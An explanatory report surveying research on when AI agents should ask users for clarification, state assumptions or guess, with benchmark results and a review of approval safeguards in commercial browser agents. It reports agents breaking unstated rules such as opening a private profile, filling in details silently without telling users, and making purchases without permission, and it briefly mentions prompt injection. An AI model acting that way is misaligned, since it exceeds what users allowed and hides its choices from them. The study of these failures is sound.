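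ProvenanceGuard, which doesn't use confidence scores, compares each action an agent proposes with the request, the tools' documentation and the record of earlier steps. It looks for evidence for the choice of tool and for each value, then checks whether the context supports any other interpretation. On one benchmark of agents' tool calls, it misjudged 2.1% of the actions that departed from the user's intent, compared with 44.3% for a language model that simply judged each action. On a second benchmark, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. These tests didn't involve browsers, and the error rates cover wrong tools and wrong values as well as unjustified interpretations.

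### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A single confidence score combines uncertainty about what the user wants with uncertainty about how to do it, although the two call for different responses. Suppose a request specifies the concert and seat, but the seats appear as tiny dots on the screen. The agent has the details it needs but may click the wrong dot, so it might report a confidence of 0.4. Now suppose the request doesn't specify which of tonight's two concerts to book, and each has a large "Buy" button. The agent can click either button easily, so it might report 0.95. If the rule is to ask the user whenever confidence drops below 0.5, the agent will ask a useless question about the dots and won't ask which concert the user wants.

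Matsnev's method has the model give two scores at each step. Request uncertainty, *u*, estimates how far the request is from being complete:

- *u* = 0 means that the request settles everything and has one correct interpretation.
- *u* = 0.5 means that it leaves at least one choice open on which the user probably has a preference.
- *u* = 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

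Action confidence, *c*, estimates whether the next action will help to complete the task, given the agent's current understanding of it. The model writes its reasoning first, then *u* with an explanation, then the action, and finally *c* with an explanation, so it considers the request before it chooses an action. If *u* is at or above a threshold θ, which Matsnev normally sets at 0.5, the prompt requires the model to ask for clarification instead of acting. The model receives all of this in its history at the next step.

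### The WebShop test

WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than 1,000 products. For WebShop-Clarification, Matsnev left half of the requests intact. From the other half he removed attributes such as "black" or "leather" and options such as a colour, which left only the type of product and the price limit. If the agent asked for clarification on one of these shortened requests, it received the original request and continued. Two older methods that use a single confidence score served as comparisons. Their prompts also told the agent to ask for clarification if the request was ambiguous. Five models attempted 100 tasks with each method.

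The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, single score | F1, single score kept in history | F1, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 |
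| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 |

Separate scores did best with every model, though the difference was negligible for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek improved because it asked for clarification far more often when a task was incomplete, while its needless questions hardly decreased. With a single score that wasn't kept in the history, its rates work out to requests on 5 of the 50 incomplete tasks and 31 of the 50 complete ones. With separate scores, it asked on 35 and 29 respectively.

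The absolute results are poor. Because half of the tasks were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The separate scores averaged 0.455, and only GLM-4.7 beat the agent that always asks. Averaged over the five models, the method was right about whether to ask 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did better in a simulated household, where its average F1 was 0.68.

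With the single score, DeepSeek oddly asked more about complete requests than incomplete ones, possibly because a detailed request contains more conditions that the shop's listings may not match. A request for any shirt under $40 fits many products, so the agent just buys one. Matsnev's labels also assume that the user always cares about the missing colour or material, but a real shopper may not, and would then find the question annoying.

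Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the average F1 in the shop to 0.291, while lowering it to 0.25 made almost no difference on average. But the best setting varied between models, so a developer who switches models would need to tune it again.

This self-assessment takes effort away from the task. On ordinary WebShop requests, GPT-5.1 succeeded 31.9% of the time with a single score and 26.1% with separate scores. On REAL, which simulates 11 real websites and is the closest of these tests to a browser agent's work, the model's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. When Matsnev looked at the tasks that failed only with separate scores, he found long discussions of whether the request was complete, followed by a perfunctory choice of action. He concludes that developers should train models to recognise incomplete requests rather than rely on a prompt.

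### What each type of gap does to a task

AM-Bench measures what happens when a request has a gap. Its 48 tasks aren't browser tasks. The agents work with files and purpose-built software tools on jobs such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and compiling a sales report, though a few, such as finding a restaurant, resemble consumer requests. Huang and colleagues wrote each task in a complete version and six incomplete ones, one for each combination in the table of ticket examples. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, which makes 20 pairs, and repeated every run three times:

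48 tasks × 7 versions × 20 pairs × 3 runs = 20,160 runs

A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full version of the task, including any left out of the version it was given. No one answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask normally left the task incomplete.

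| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Asked for clarification | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
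| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and context gaps cut it by 51.3 points. Runs with context gaps used the most tokens, about 67,000 more per run than those with complete requests. Huang and colleagues think the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

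Constraint gaps cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. The agents finished the work but broke rules along the way. This is the most worrying pattern for a shopper because the result looks fine. For example, a user may receive their tickets and never learn that the agent gave their phone number to a marketing list.

The test exaggerates this danger. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version prohibits the agent from opening a private profile. The version with missing constraints omits that rule, removes the warning from the tool's description and encourages the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the profile is doing roughly what the request suggested. The zero success rate shows that agents don't guess a hidden rule when the request encourages them to break it, and most people wouldn't either. The low completion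 rate for missing goals has a similar cause, since one such request names a file without specifying what to do with it.

An incomplete task doesn't prove that the agent recognised that the request was missing information. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one combination of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Codex. When goals were missing, 112 of 141 runs ended with the task incomplete and no rule broken. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of those runs and asked nothing in the other 57.

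The two models that did best on complete requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, came fourth and last on average across the incomplete versions. The harness greatly affected how often agents asked for clarification. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that asked with the average for the same task, model and harness on the complete request:

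estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate on the complete request. The gains average 15.3 percentage points for goal gaps, 8.1 for context gaps and about 3 for constraint gaps. The calculation assumes that the agent gets all the missing information from one question, even if it asked about only part of it. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before asking, so it probably overstates the benefit of each question.

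The gain for constraints is small because agents rarely asked. They asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, which covered 4.2% of the failures that full information could have fixed, compared with 37.0% for missing goals. In the runs with missing constraints where an agent did ask, the estimated success rate rises from zero to 64.8%. By this estimate, agents lose far more by failing to recognise gaps than by failing to use the answers.

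### Asking, assuming or not noticing

An agent that recognises a gap in a request can ask about it, or it can state an assumption and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how often agents do either. They tested deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, so the study doesn't cover shopping or form-filling.

Wen and colleagues began with real queries from three junior researchers, who used one of the agents for two weeks and rewrote their questions whenever the answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 rewritten questions, the final version contained information missing from the first. People often discover what they left out only when they see the wrong answer. The team then removed the same types of information from benchmark questions: the scope (such as a place or period), technical terms, and preferences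 about the answer.

GPT-5.4 mini sorted each response into one of three categories. "Ask" means the agent asked the user a question instead of answering. "Assume" means it acknowledged that information was missing, stated an assumption and answered. "Unaware" means it answered with no sign of recognising the gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses (a kappa of 0.92). The table gives the rates for questions with all three types of information removed.

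| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
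| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked for clarification with any regularity, and mainly when Wen and colleagues had removed nearly everything from the question. When they removed only the scope, it asked in 1.7% of ResearchQA runs and never on the other two benchmarks. The "unaware" rates may be slightly too high, since an agent could notice a gap without writing about it, though the effect on the user is the same.

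The resulting answers look trustworthy. On ResearchQA, the agents' scores fell by 60% to 65% on the fully stripped questions, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly on the two benchmarks where Wen and colleagues could measure it. When they removed the surgical context from a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

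In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than those from agents that showed no awareness of the gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may acknowledge the worst gaps and overlook the milder ones, where a guess is more likely to be right. The score also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can spot a mistaken one.

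The agents' searches may offer another way to detect a gap. When details were removed from the user's question, the agents' search queries contained fewer words from the question and, in most cases, more words that came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues suggest that a rise in such words could be a warning that the agent is filling in information itself. A browser agent might similarly enter a shirt size that appears in neither the request nor the user's saved details.

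## How an agent chooses between asking, assuming and guessing

An agent that recognises that "under $150" has two readings can respond in four ways. It can ask the user, or infer the answer from what it knows about them, such as an earlier order in which they paid $140 for two seats. It can also state an assumption, such as that $150 is the limit for both tickets, and carry on, or pick a reading without telling the user.

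An agent that asks questions uses up time the user hoped to save by handing over the task, but one that guesses without telling the user may buy the wrong seats. The sensible choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how much a question would bother the user.

### A simple rule for asking

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong choice to the user, and *q* the cost of a question, including the user's time and annoyance. Assume for now that the user answers at once and that the answer settles the matter. Then

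expected cost of guessing = p × L

expected cost of asking = q

and the agent should ask when p × L > q.

Suppose a user values the attention it takes to answer a question at $2 (all the amounts here are invented). If the agent has a 30% chance of making a $40 mistake, the average loss from guessing is $12, so it should ask. If it has the same doubt about a grocery item that the user could swap with $1 worth of effort, the average loss is only 30 cents, so the question isn't worth asking.

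The agent should ask when its level of doubt exceeds q/L. This threshold is 5% for the $40 mistake, so the agent should ask even when it is fairly sure. For the grocery item, the threshold is 200%, so no amount of doubt justifies a question. A fixed uncertainty threshold, like the 0.5 in Matsnev's method, can't be right for both decisions because it ignores what a mistake would cost.

The same calculation works for the other two options. Suppose the user's past orders would reduce the chance of error from 30% to 4%. Suppose also that reading a stated assumption takes attention worth 25 cents, and that the user catches half of the wrong assumptions before they do harm.

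| Choice | Expected cost, $40 mistake | Expected cost, $1 mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | $12.00 | $0.30 |
| State an assumption | $6.25 | $0.40 |
| Ask | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Infer from past orders | $1.60 | $0.04 |

If past orders are informative, the agent should use them without interrupting the user. If there aren't any, it should ask when a mistake would be expensive and guess when it would be cheap. Stating an assumption works better when the user is watching. If they would catch nine out of ten wrong assumptions, the expected cost of this approach for the $40 mistake falls to $1.45, less than the cost of asking. The agent can also reduce L, the loss from a mistake, for example by choosing a refundable ticket.

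The idea behind the rule is old. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* is about software in which the person and the program can each take the lead. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, cite it for the principle that an agent must weigh the benefit of asking against the cost of interrupting. (They are a different team from the one behind ClawBench.)

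### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on a decent estimate of p, and Matsnev's results suggest that agents are badly overconfident. If the real chance of a $40 mistake is 30% but the agent puts it at 3%, it calculates an expected loss of $1.20 and doesn't ask, when the user actually loses $12 on average.

The answer also may not settle the matter. If it does so with probability *a*, the agent should ask when a × p × L > q. In the $40 case, a question with a one in ten chance of getting a usable answer is worth $1.20, which is less than it costs to ask.

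Some questions get no useful answer because the user hasn't formed a preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying their first pair of hiking boots. They can state a size and a budget, but they can't say what lug depth they want if they have never heard of the term, which refers to the tread. Borrowing a scheme from economics, Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features by what the buyer needs in order to form a preference:

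- For search features, such as price, a question is enough.
- For experience features, the buyer has to see some examples.
- For credence features, the buyer needs an explanation, such as how viscose differs from lyocell.

In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, they saw a question about one feature and could answer it or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Any non-blank answer counted as a preference, so the study doesn't show that people would have stuck to these preferences in a shop.

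CoShop, the benchmark in the same paper, applies the idea to simulated users. The agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the item that matches their full set of preferences, including any they haven't formed yet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but the agent and shopper together scored 27.6% after a conversation. None of the five models scored above 56% after a conversation in any of the three catalogues. Sometimes the shopper didn't recognise the right item among the five because the agent had described it poorly or never mentioned the feature that set it apart.

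CoShop probably exaggerates the problem. It lists waterproofing as a feature that clothes shoppers can judge only from examples, and the author's name as one that book buyers need to have explained, but most people can say whether they want a waterproof coat. The basic argument still applies to the concert. Someone who has never been to the venue may not be able to answer "Stalls or balcony?", but could easily choose between photographs of the view from each.

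### Whether agents ask enough

Journalists have run into both kinds of error. When Wired tried Chrome's auto browse in January 2026, the agent went with the first three jackets listed and picked concert seats in different rows. Almost any pair of concertgoers would rather have answered a short question about the seats. In The Verge's trial of AI browsers a month earlier, the assistants kept asking questions or made mistakes. These trials are too small to show which error is more common, so the rest of the evidence comes from benchmarks, none of which tests a browser agent on live shopping sites.

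*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 Android apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. In the paper's example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The clearest version lists every step in the app, and the next gives all the details without the steps. The "incomplete" version mentions only a Filet-O-Fish, and the "ambiguous" one only a hamburger meal. A simulated user who knows the full order answers questions from any agent able to ask them.

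In Sun and colleagues' test, AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2 couldn't ask the user questions. AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with step-by-step instructions, but neither agent completed any of the ambiguous ones. Another agent, Fairy, could ask questions. When the researchers switched questions off and reran the tasks with incomplete instructions that Fairy had completed, it failed all of them.

The zeros are largely a result of the test's design. To stop agents from succeeding by luck, Sun and colleagues made the hidden detail differ from the app's default wherever possible. If the app offers Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. Many real customers do want the default, so an agent that guesses would often satisfy them. AmbiBench shows what happens when a guess is wrong, but not how often guesses would be wrong in real use.

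Agents also seldom asked questions, which limited the benefit of being able to ask. On average, Fairy's better configuration obtained 17.7% of the missing details through questions, UI-TARS 12.0% and Qwen3-VL 2.4%. Sun and colleagues call the agents "polite but lazy" because their questions were mostly appropriate but too few.

### What only the user can supply

An agent with access to the user's history shouldn't ask about every detail a request leaves out. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which missing details to ask about and which to infer from the history. Their benchmark runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps belonging to a fictional user. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as bookings, payments and messages, and must carry out 130 underspecified requests.

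Each missing detail is either inferable from the log or "ask-only", meaning the agent can learn it only by asking. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant Jordan normally books, but not how many people are coming tomorrow or at what time. The agents were instructed to try the log first, and to ask instead of guessing if a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently.

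The table gives each agent's results as percentages. "Details sought" is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. "Useful requests" is the share of its requests for information that obtained a new ask-only detail, rather than something inferable, irrelevant or already answered.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Inferable choices right | Ask-only choices right | Details sought | Useful requests |
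|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

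Claude Opus 5, the best agent, asked about fewer than half of the details it could learn only by asking (44.3% in the paper's text, 44.2% in its table). It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, so it usually made a booking, but often for the wrong time or number of people. Guessing worked better than the benchmark's design would suggest. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of these details but made the right choice on 39.3%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they are averaged differently.

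Ning and colleagues read the failed runs of two agents and found two kinds of error on ask-only details. In a "silent guess", the agent treats the detail as unspecified but fills it in without asking. Asked to book a ride for Jordan "with friends", one agent assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car with one seat too few. In a "silent default", the agent never considers the detail. Asked for a round trip "for a few days coming up", it accepted the dates that the flight app had filled in. A better rule for when to ask could prevent silent guesses but wouldn't help with silent defaults, because the agent never gets as far as choosing whether to ask.

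Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. An out-of-stock message is easier to notice than a date the user never gave. Even so, one agent ran ten different searches for an out-of-stock ribeye, although the user, Jordan, would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.

With more history, the agent asked fewer questions, including fewer of those it needed to ask. Qwen3.8-27B sought 33.6% of the details it could get only by asking the user when it had no log, but 21.2% when it had the full log, although the extra events couldn't have contained the answers. A browser agent that can read its user's email and past orders may therefore be better at recalling their favourite seats but less likely to check how many people are coming tonight.

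### What happens when agents ask more

Ning and colleagues also tried a separate question phase. Before touching the phone, the agent had to compare the request with the log, list any unresolved details and ask about them. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85.0% of the ask-only details, up from 25.7%, and completed 53.8% of the tasks, up from 39.2%. But the share of its questions that were useful fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate rose from 26.2% to 35.4%, with a smaller drop in the share of useful questions.

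The rule gives a rough idea of whether the extra questions were worthwhile. Sonnet 5 asked 1.13 more questions per task (1.37, up from 0.24) and completed 14.6 more tasks per hundred. At the hypothetical price of $2 per question, each additional completed task cost about $15 in questions. That is worth paying to book the right flight but not to buy the right carton of milk, so the agent could do better by asking only about the flight.

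Agents respond to being told that questions burden the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office, coding and tool-use tasks and tested models from late 2025. They first ran agents on each shortened task to find out whether the missing information mattered. They classed a gap as outcome-critical if every attempt failed and as benign if the agents reliably filled it in. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a note saying either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure.

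When the user was described as waiting, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs and reached an average of 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints. When the user was described as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and reached 56.0%. To some extent, it dropped the questions that mattered less, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive. An agent can therefore make the trade-off crudely from a plain description of the user, without any dollar amounts.

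Models differ a lot in how often they ask. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. The chance to ask raised pass@3 by 32 percentage points for both, so GPT-5.2's additional questions brought no further gain. On the coding tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained none. Sonnet had less to gain because it already did better without questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

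Pu and colleagues also found that agents can find a vague reference harder to handle than an omission. Phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while they sometimes noticed when a detail had been deleted. A request for "tonight's concert" could therefore be riskier than one with no date.

### Users who miscommunicate or change their minds

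Apart from CoShop, the tests so far assume that the user knows what they want, sticks to it and answers correctly. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops these assumptions. In its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, the opening request may leave something out, rest on a false belief or give a wrong value. Each question uses up some of the simulated user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little remains, the agent has to act on what it knows.

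The user's goal can also change, sometimes because of a question the agent asks. If an agent asks whether the balcony is acceptable, a concertgoer may realise they would rather pay more and sit near the stage. The simulated user doesn't state the new goal in full, so an agent that keeps working towards the old one may never detect the change.

The table shows the percentage of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed under different methods. WebShop is the simulated shop from Matsnev's experiments, and the other two are simulated customer-service desks.

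| Method | WebShop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask, a plain questioning method | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Best method tested | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

Questions helped much more in the service-desk tasks than in WebShop. In WebShop, only 36% of Just Ask's questions targeted a requirement that was still hidden. The agent uncovered about a third of the hidden information, and most of its successes came from correctly inferring the rest. Belief Graph, a questioning method, completed only 45.6% of the WebShop tasks, fewer than an agent that asked nothing. Badly chosen questions can evidently make results worse when they use up the user's patience.

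When users changed their minds in WebShop, the agent that never asked succeeded 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Just Ask and 53.3% for the best method. These differences are modest but in the same direction as the overall results. Asking about a preference the agent has already recorded isn't always redundant, because the preference may have changed.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues compared their simulated misunderstandings with 16,596 real sessions on a company's general-purpose agent, which they don't name. Among the sessions on which two judges fully agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. These sessions took more tool calls and received lower scores. Leaving out the disputed sessions may have raised or lowered the rate, and other researchers can't check it because the data are private. The finding still supports the premise that users often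 fail to say what they mean.

### Limiting the number of questions

An interruption budget caps how many questions an agent may ask during a task. Once the agent reaches the cap, the harness blocks any further questions and the agent proceeds without the answers. In the version that Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested, required exchanges such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations don't count towards the cap.

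Their measure of the user's burden takes account of what the agent asks as well as how often. Each question costs one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it isn't worth asking:

attention cost of a question = 1 + e + w

Here e = 1 − (readability out of 20)/20 and w = 1 − (value out of 10)/10. A language model assigns both scores. A clear, necessary question about whether $150 covers both tickets might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, for a penalty of 1.2 units. An equally clear question about a date the user has already given might score 1 for value, for a penalty of 2.0.

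To check the measure, two professional annotators read pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they rated the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time. Needless questions accounted for most of the difference, and the number of words in the questions made little difference.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested eight models in WebShop and at retail, airline and telecom service desks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a budget, agents averaged 2.84 questions per session and 49.4 points out of 100 for the task.

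| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The paper's main result is that agents with question budgets keep 86% to 94% of the reward. These percentages make the budgets look better than they are, because agents earn most of their points without asking questions. By the table's figures, an agent that asked no questions would score about 35. A one-question budget loses half of the points that questions add.

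Questions beyond a three-question limit add about 1.8 points for each unit of user attention they take. The limit is therefore better for users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention, and worse for more patient users. This is the earlier rule for when to ask, with points in place of dollars. Telling agents to ask sparingly was a poor substitute for a limit, since it reduced the attention they took by only 16%.

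The right number of questions to allow also depends on the model. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Under one plausible weighting of the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A cap strict enough to protect users from a model that asks poor questions would therefore also limit models that ask useful ones.

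A budget doesn't determine which questions the agent should ask, so Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues added a review step. The model checks each proposed question against a record of everything the user has said, then approves it, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. The review removed 20% of the questions that scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those that scored 8 or above. Without the record, the model discarded good and bad questions alike.

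On shopping tasks in WebShop, the review sometimes blocked a needed question because it mistook the options listed on a product page for the user's preferences. A jacket being available in blue doesn't mean the user wants blue. The bigger problem was that agents failed to ask needed questions in the first place. Each request left about seven requirements unstated, and even agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31.1% of them.

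### Limits of simulated users

Almost all of these results depend on a language model playing the user. Ning and colleagues checked 89 answers from their simulated user by hand and found that 86 were accurate and addressed exactly what the agent had asked. Two answers had the wrong content, and in both cases the agent had asked an unnecessary question and the simulated user had to improvise. To avoid this, AmbiBench's simulated user replies that it has no preference, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may still invent an answer or contradict itself.

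A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In most of the benchmarks, those instructions are never to volunteer information, so that the agent gets no help in spotting what is missing. A person asked "What time?" might well reply "7:30, and there'll be five of us", giving the agent a detail it hadn't asked for.

The instructions given to simulated users can reverse a result. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with a one-question limit and the review step. Its reward rose by 11.7 points when the simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but fell by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. They point out that nobody knows which setting is more realistic. The agent took up less of the users' attention in both.

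Simulated users also tend to know too much. If the user can answer questions about any feature, the agent's best strategy is to ask many at the start, and Saracay and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine. Such a benchmark can reward behaviour that would drive a real shopper away. Drift-Bench++ adds variety with five personalities, which judges could distinguish using only the messages, but this shows only that the simulated users differ from one another, not that they resemble people.

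The burden a question puts on the user is the least certain quantity. The annotators who rated the tiring conversations were reading transcripts, not waiting for tickets or being interrupted at work. Simulated users reply immediately, but if a real user takes fifteen minutes to notice the question about the $150 and the site holds the seats for ten, they lose the tickets because the agent asked.

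## When an agent stops for approval or hands back control

An agent may need to go back to the user at the end of a booking, when the seats are in the basket and only payment remains. In a confirmation request, the agent asks the user to approve a specific action before taking it, such as paying $148 for seats F12 and F13. A clarification question, such as whether $150 covers both tickets, comes earlier and can keep the agent from choosing the wrong seats. If the user only notices the mistake at checkout, they can refuse to pay, but the agent has to search again and the right seats may be gone.

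A confirmation request can catch errors that a clarifying question would not prevent. An agent may click the wrong seats even when the user has specified exactly which ones to book, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection). Some agents also hand control back to the user for steps such as typing a password, as Mariner did.

### Which actions are hard to undo

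An agent's mistakes range from a wrong search, which wastes a few seconds, to a wrong payment, which can be permanent. The table ranks common actions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, alongside the safeguards Google lists for auto browse.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Auto browse safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and comparing | Nothing to undo | Approval of the plan at the start |
| Filling a basket | Remove the item | None listed |
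| Scheduling an event | Cancel it and tell any guests | Confirmation |
| Creating an account | Close it, though the site may keep the data | Handover |
| Submitting a form or sending a message | The recipient already has the information | Confirmation |
| Paying for something refundable | Cancel or return it, perhaps for a fee | Handover |
| Paying for a final-sale item | Often impossible | Handover |

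The safeguards don't quite follow the ranking. Google's list treats booking a hotel room with free cancellation the same as buying a non-refundable concert ticket. It also leaves account creation to the user but lets the agent send a message once the user confirms it, although most people would find it easier to close an account than to take back a message.

### Product rules

Google's wording leaves room for exceptions. The agent "may ask" the user to take over for a purchase, and it "aims to ask" for confirmation of the other steps. When auto browse launched, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy or post button themselves, while The Decoder reported that the agent asked for confirmation. Having users press the button is safer, because an agent can still click the wrong one after it gets approval.

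Google warns that auto browse may buy something without permission, so the handover evidently can't be relied on. Google also lists the opposite error, in which the agent asks the user to take over a step it can normally do, but gives no rate for either. It holds the user responsible for "Gemini's actions during a task," including unexpected purchases.

Under the broader rule in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work should ask before any action that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. At launch, the cloud browser couldn't sign in or pay, so a task stopped if the site required either. A CAPTCHA could also stop a task, and ChatGPT could then return the page for the user to review.

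OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types the password, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, Voorhees reports. The session then stays open on OpenAI's computer, so the agent keeps its access after the task ends unless the user clears the browser data.

According to OpenAI, when the agent in the ChatGPT desktop app uses a website's own tools, it asks for approval immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the agent pauses on sites such as banks to make sure that the user is watching, but the user doesn't have to approve each click there.

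The strictest check is on payments. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Wallet for some US subscribers. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or a similar check. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, so this check should work even when the agent fails to stop for approval. Wallet also hides the real card details from the agent and the merchant. OpenAI says that approval doesn't confirm an order, and that users should look for the merchant's own confirmation.

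Anthropic lets users of Claude in Chrome choose among three modes. In "Manually approve", the agent asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", it reviews its own actions for safety, blocks any it considers unsafe and asks the user when it needs approval. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the approval requests and the automatic checks. Anthropic says the side panel starts in the automatic mode, so most users probably rely on the agent's own judgement about when to stop. The agent also asks permission before it opens a financial site.

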